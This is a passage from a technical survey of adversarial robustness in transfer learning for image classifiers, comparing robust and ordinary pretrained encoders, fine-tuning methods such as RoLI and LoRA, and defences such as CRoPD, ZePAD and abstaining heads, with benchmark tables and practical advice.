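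| Trained weights | CIFAR-10: ordinary encoder, adversarial tuning | CIFAR-10: robust encoder, clean tuning | CIFAR-10: robust encoder, adversarial tuning | Caltech: ordinary encoder, adversarial tuning | Caltech: robust encoder, clean tuning | Caltech: robust encoder, adversarial tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51.79 | 0.92 | 59.12 | 34.77 | 0.16 | 49.13 |
| Adapters | 32.83 | 4.26 | 55.70 | 10.27 | 3.90 | 52.73 |
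| LoRA | 47.67 | 13.51 | 56.88 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 50.25 |
| Biases | 35.02 | 7.06 | 56.94 | 1.44 | 0.79 | 52.43 |
| Prompts | 35.12 | 14.62 | 57.38 | 18.36 | 11.50 | 53.07 |
| Head only | 1.62 | 21.91 | 37.30 | 0.60 | 47.10 | 54.47 |

Only full fine-tuning made an ordinary encoder substantially robust on both datasets. Parameter-efficient methods leave most of the encoder's fragile computation in place, so the few trainable weights have to cancel its sensitivity. The amount of data also matters. LoRA came within about four points of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has thousands of training images per class, but on Caltech its clean accuracy was 0.29%, no better than guessing. Bias tuning on Caltech had 1.44% accuracy with and without the attack, which is consistent with always predicting the same class.

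Hua and colleagues found that a larger ordinary training set did not make up for the lack of robust pretraining. After adversarial full fine-tuning, CLIP's image encoder reached 5.29% robust accuracy on Caltech, compared with 25.91% for an ordinary ImageNet encoder of the same design and 36.68% for a robust one.

The clean-tuning columns show how much robustness a classifier inherits without adversarial tuning. Full fine-tuning on clean data inherits almost none. A linear head trained on clean Caltech images had 47.10% robust accuracy, only two points below adversarial full fine-tuning, and its clean accuracy was higher (85.01% against 77.35%). The same procedure gave 21.91% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so whether to freeze the encoder depends on the task.

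### Forecasting whether a frozen encoder will be enough

Hua and colleagues propose a forecast that needs only clean training. The user trains two classifiers on clean images, one by linear probing (LP) and one by full fine-tuning (FT), and computes the relative difference in clean accuracy:

$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{LP}) - \mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{FT})}{\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{FT})}.$$

Over 51 models and five datasets, the ratio between clean accuracy after probing and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.896 with the same ratio for robust accuracy after adversarial probing and adversarial fine-tuning. With the Swin network on Caltech, probing was 3% less accurate than fine-tuning on clean images, and adversarial probing was 11% more robust than adversarial fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, probing was 8% less accurate on clean images, and adversarial probing was 37% less robust.

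The correlation probably overstates how well the forecast works on a new dataset. Each data point pairs a probed model with a fine-tuned one, so the same models recur in many points, and there are only five datasets. The AS score is a separate check that needs no training, but it detects only large failures.

### Robust linear initialisation

Adversarial fine-tuning normally starts with a random head. The attack then uses the gradients of a head that knows nothing about the task, and the first updates can damage features that were already robust. Robust linear initialisation (RoLI), the procedure that Hua and colleagues recommend, avoids this:

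1. Take a robust encoder, freeze it and attach a random linear head.
2. Train the head alone on adversarial examples. Hua and colleagues use seven PGD steps at 8/255.
3. Unfreeze the weights that the chosen method trains. For adapters and LoRA, set the new modules to zero, so that the classifier starts out identical to the one from step 2.
4. Continue adversarial training, usually at a lower learning rate, and keep the version that does best on validation images.

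The table gives the Swin network's AutoAttack accuracy in per cent. The budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the others.

| Dataset | Adversarial probing only | Adversarial full fine-tuning, random head | Adversarial full fine-tuning with RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6 | 54.9 | 56.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.4 | 31.8 | 32.7 |
| Caltech256 | 65.7 | 62.6 | 70.4 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 40.4 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
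| Stanford Dogs (breeds) | 73.5 | 42.5 | 73.5 |

The average gain over a random head is 8.7 points, but 3.1 without Stanford Dogs. On that dataset, RoLI only matches the head from step 2, so the later fine-tuning added nothing. Stanford Dogs also takes its photographs and breeds from ImageNet, the encoder's pretraining data, so it is an easy case for a frozen encoder. With the parameter-efficient methods, the average gain was one to three points, but on the bird species RoLI lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of bias tuning from 46.2% to 43.5%.

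Training the initial head on clean images takes less computation than RoLI and can keep part of its benefit. After adversarial full fine-tuning on Caltech, PGD accuracy was 49.13% from a random head, 52.85% from a clean-trained head and 55.42% with RoLI. On CIFAR-10, the clean-trained head gave almost the same result as a random one.

The perturbation budget used in pretraining also limits a frozen encoder's robustness. On dogs, adversarial probing's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 73.5% at 4/255, the pretraining budget, to 30.9% at 8/255. Accuracy for adapters with a random head fell from 68.5% to 36.3%. A user who needs robustness to larger perturbations therefore has to train more than the head.

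### One-step attacks during fine-tuning

Replacing seven PGD steps with a single FGSM step cuts the passes through the network per update from eight to two. One-step training failed when Mądry and colleagues trained from random weights, but it seems to work better in fine-tuning. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* reports that one-step adversarial fine-tuning of a pretrained network comes close to PGD fine-tuning in robust accuracy.

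A plausible reason is that a pretrained network changes less during tuning, so it is less likely to develop gradients that mislead a one-step attack. Because this failure can appear suddenly in training from random weights, it makes sense to run a short PGD test on validation images after every epoch and stop training if PGD accuracy collapses while FGSM accuracy stays high.

### Do robust encoders still win when the user can choose among many?

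Hua and colleagues compared few encoders, whereas *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters, including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids of the two. It tunes each network on six small datasets with 1,020 to 6,922 training images, using two losses (ordinary adversarial training and TRADES) and three protocols: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs.

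All three protocols train on adversarial examples with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The researchers measure accuracy on clean images, under AutoAttack in the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms, and on images with common corruptions such as blur and noise, for a total of 7,200 measurements. Within each protocol, they rank the 80 combinations of network and loss by Borda score, which awards points for every rival beaten on each dataset and type of perturbation. They also sum the 30 accuracies of each combination, which can be divided by 30 to get the average accuracy.

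Ranked by Borda score, networks with adversarial pretraining took the first eight places under linear probing and the first four after five epochs of full fine-tuning, but the best of them came ninth after 50 epochs. The top network after 50 epochs was ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network with ordinary supervised pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, tuned with TRADES. Its average accuracy was 66%, compared with 30% for the best result under linear probing and 26% for the best after five epochs.

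The linear-probing ranking is less reliable than it looks. EfficientNet-B0, a small ordinary network, took ninth and tenth place with average accuracies of 3.3% and 1.8%, while guessing would give about 1.8% on these datasets. A head that always predicts one class keeps that accuracy under attack, so it outranks an accurate but fragile classifier that falls to zero. By average accuracy, the robust networks placed first and fifth, and ordinary ones placed second to fourth.

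Differences in pretraining data also confound the comparison, because all the robust networks were pretrained on the standard thousand-class ImageNet, while several of the leading networks used far larger datasets. The next table compares ordinary and robust versions of the same architecture, both pretrained on the standard ImageNet and tuned with TRADES. The entries are average accuracies in per cent, calculated from the published sums.

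| Architecture | Probing: ordinary | Probing: robust | 50 epochs of full fine-tuning: ordinary | 50 epochs of full fine-tuning: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 18.7 | 11.3 | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 14.6 | 25.2 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 10.3 | 16.6 | 29.6 | 32.8 |
| DeiT-Small (transformer) | 9.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 44.0 |
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 14.5 | 5.8 | 41.7 | 30.9 |

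With equal pretraining data, robust pretraining improved the average for three of the five architectures under probing. It also improved the average for three after long fine-tuning, though by less than a point for ConvNeXt-Base. The two largest networks did worse under probing when they were pretrained robustly. Their heads may not have trained properly, since Hua and colleagues got good results from probing a robust network of similar size.

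The training schedule makes such failures likely. With batches of about a thousand images, an epoch on these datasets is one to seven updates, so the five-epoch protocol makes 5 to 35 updates. The search for good settings was also limited to 140 minutes per combination, which allows fewer trials for large networks. The benchmark results therefore depend on how easily a network can be tuned with little computation as much as on how robust its features are.

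The benchmark's results on full fine-tuning differ from those of Hua and colleagues, who found that robust encoders did better in every comparison. Hua and colleagues used transformers, tested at 8/255 and measured only accuracy under attack, whereas two fifths of the benchmark's score comes from clean and corrupted images. Architecture also matters a lot. With CLIP pretraining, a ConvNeXt-Base came fourth in the benchmark after 50 epochs, and a ViT-Base came thirtieth.

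TRADES beat ordinary adversarial training overall, and its advantage grew with network size. Robust networks also did better when the tuning loss differed from the pretraining loss. But they were all pretrained with ordinary adversarial training, so switching losses always meant tuning with TRADES, and the improvement may come from TRADES rather than from the switch.

### A robust auto-encoder in front of a frozen model

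Some users don't have the resources to train the encoder adversarially. For them, *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes CRoPD, which leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network to clean up its input.

The small network is an auto-encoder. One part, $c$, compresses an image into a short code, and the other, $d$, rebuilds an image from the code. Training uses unlabelled downstream images and minimises

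$$\sum_x \Big[\|d(c(x))-x\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell_{\mathrm{con}}\big(c(x+\delta),\,c(x)\big)\Big].$$

The reconstruction term keeps the rebuilt image close to the original. The contrastive term keeps the code of an attacked image close to that of the clean image and away from the codes of other images. Afterwards, the user passes every image through $c$ and $d$, feeds the rebuilt image to the frozen encoder $g$ and fits a new head $W$ on clean data, so the classifier is $W g(d(c(x)))$. The adversarial training does not use the large model.

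Liu and colleagues explain why they do not simply train the auto-encoder to rebuild clean images from attacked ones. They construct a case in which the average error of such a reconstruction is very small and the classifier still fails, because the remaining error falls where the classifier is sensitive. Their theorem instead bounds the rise in the downstream loss under attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}-\mathcal{L}\;\le\; C\,\sqrt{2-2\tau\big(\ln(N+1)-L_{\mathrm{con}}\big)}.$$

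Here $L_{\mathrm{con}}$ is the adversarial contrastive loss, $\tau$ its temperature and $N$ the number of negative examples. The square root stands for the distance between the clean and attacked codes after scaling both to length 1. $C$ is the Lipschitz constant of the downstream loss as a function of the code.

The guarantee may be weak because $C$ depends on the whole downstream predictor, which includes everything after the code, even the frozen encoder whose fragility was the reason for adding the defence. If the clean and attacked codes have a cosine of 0.99, the square root is 0.14. With $C=50$, the loss could then rise by 7, about three times the loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes. The defence can still help because the attacker can no longer send arbitrary pixel patterns to the encoder, only images that the decoder can produce, but the theorem does not guarantee that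 those images are safe.

Liu and colleagues report better downstream robustness with the auto-encoder. The strength of this evidence depends on the attack used, because the auto-encoder, encoder and head form one differentiable network, and an adaptive attacker can run PGD through all of it. A user should run AutoAttack on the complete system before relying on the method.

### Combining public encoders with a private one

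ZePAD, which Lei and colleagues call a "zero-sacrifice" defence, is meant to protect against encoder-only attackers. Earlier defences against these attackers reduce clean accuracy. Gen-AF, for example, raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, and users must retune it for each task.

ZePAD uses three encoders, each with its own head:

1. Two are public encoders from different self-supervised methods, on the theory that a perturbation made for one is less likely to work on the other. The user fine-tunes both on adversarial examples with a classification loss and a second loss that keeps the distances between attacked images' features similar to those between clean images' features.
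2. The user trains the third encoder locally, on clean images only.
3. For each input, a decision rule weighs the branches by their confidence. Lei and colleagues expect the local encoder to be more confident on clean images and the tuned encoders to be more confident on adversarial ones.

A gap between the branches' confidence can also flag an input as adversarial, with no extra training.

The average clean accuracies below, in per cent, cover 11 self-supervised methods with encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10.

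| Downstream task | Baseline | ZePAD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34 | 93.57 |
| STL10 | 82.63 | 82.51 |
| Animal photographs | 88.52 | 98.14 |
| Twenty ImageNet classes | 63.09 | 73.41 |
| Traffic signs | 79.18 | 94.51 |
| House numbers | 66.41 | 94.59 |

Clean accuracy rose most where the task least resembles the pretraining data, probably because of the local encoder. A network trained on photographs of house numbers will classify them better than one pretrained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Users still benefit, but the gain comes from adding a network trained for the task, so it does not show that a defense can improve robustness without reducing clean accuracy. Clean accuracy fell for 4 of the 11 encoders on CIFAR-10, by up to 3.83 points, and for 6 on STL10. The table's results also come from tuning and testing on the same dataset, so they do not test the claim that one round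 of tuning serves many tasks.

Lei and colleagues report that ZePAD improves robust accuracy by up to about 73 points for some encoders and tasks, but their threat model does not include an attacker who has all three encoders. Such an attacker could target the decision rule with a perturbation that makes the local encoder confidently wrong. This is not difficult, because PGD on the cross-entropy loss already pushes a classifier toward confident errors, and the local encoder has had no adversarial training. ZePAD therefore depends on keeping the local encoder secret. Secrecy protects less against an attacker who can send many queries, since Square Attack broke all eight of Çağatan and colleagues' classifiers without using their weights.

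### Heads that can decline to answer

A user can also let the head abstain when an input's features lie too close to a decision boundary. Suppose no attack within the budget can move the features by more than $r$, and the head answers only when the features it receives are more than $r$ from the nearest boundary. If it answers "dog" for an attacked image, the clean image's features must also be on the "dog" side, because they are within $r$ of the attacked image's features. The attacker can cause an abstention but cannot turn a correct prediction into a wrong answer.

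This works only if $r$ is small compared with the margins. The displacements that Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured on ordinary encoders are so large that a head following the rule would abstain on nearly every input. Even with the robust CIFAR-100 encoder of Nern and colleagues, most test images failed the margin criterion, so the head would abstain on them.

*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can move the features any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace. The paper proves that this attacker can defeat any classifier that must always answer, while a classifier that may abstain on unusual inputs can withstand the attack if the classes are well separated. In high dimensions, moving in a random direction rarely brings an image close to examples of another class, so the attacked image usually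 ends up far from all known examples, where the classifier abstains.

Real attackers choose perturbations by gradient descent, not at random. The targeted attack described earlier, which gives an image nearly the same features as a chosen image from another class, would not trigger an abstention. An abstaining head on an ordinary encoder can therefore catch careless attacks, but not one that moves an image's features to the middle of another class.

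### Advice by situation

The user should start with linear probing on clean images if a robust encoder exists, the downstream images resemble its pretraining images, and the expected attacks stay within its pretraining perturbation budget. Linear probing takes the least computation, and on Caltech it came within two points of adversarial full fine-tuning. Training the head on adversarial examples then usually adds some robustness but lowers clean accuracy by a few points. The user should avoid fine-tuning the whole encoder on clean images at budgets near 8/255.

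If the images differ from the pretraining data, or the perturbation budget is larger than the encoder's developers used, retraining only the head will probably not be enough. The user should fine-tune adversarially, starting with a head that already fits the features. Full fine-tuning with RoLI had the best average in Hua and colleagues' tests, and LoRA or bias tuning are reasonable when memory is limited. Adding a spectral penalty may not help, since Yang and colleagues found that penalties during fine-tuning usually reduced adversarial distance.

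A user who has no robust encoder but has enough computation to adversarially fine-tune a whole network can start with a large convolutional network pretrained in the ordinary way on a large dataset and fine-tune it with TRADES for many epochs. This combination led the 2025 benchmark on small datasets at 4/255. Adversarially training only the head of such a pretrained network, or only a few added weights with little data, fails. One-step attacks can reduce the computation if the user checks robustness with PGD during training.

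A user who has only a fragile encoder and cannot train it should assume that anyone who has the classifier's weights or can query it freely can fool it. An auto-encoder or a private second encoder may stop images that an attacker prepared on the public model, and query limits slow black-box attacks. Even with these defenses, the user should not use the classifier where an adversary would gain from a wrong answer, unless a person reviews the important decisions.
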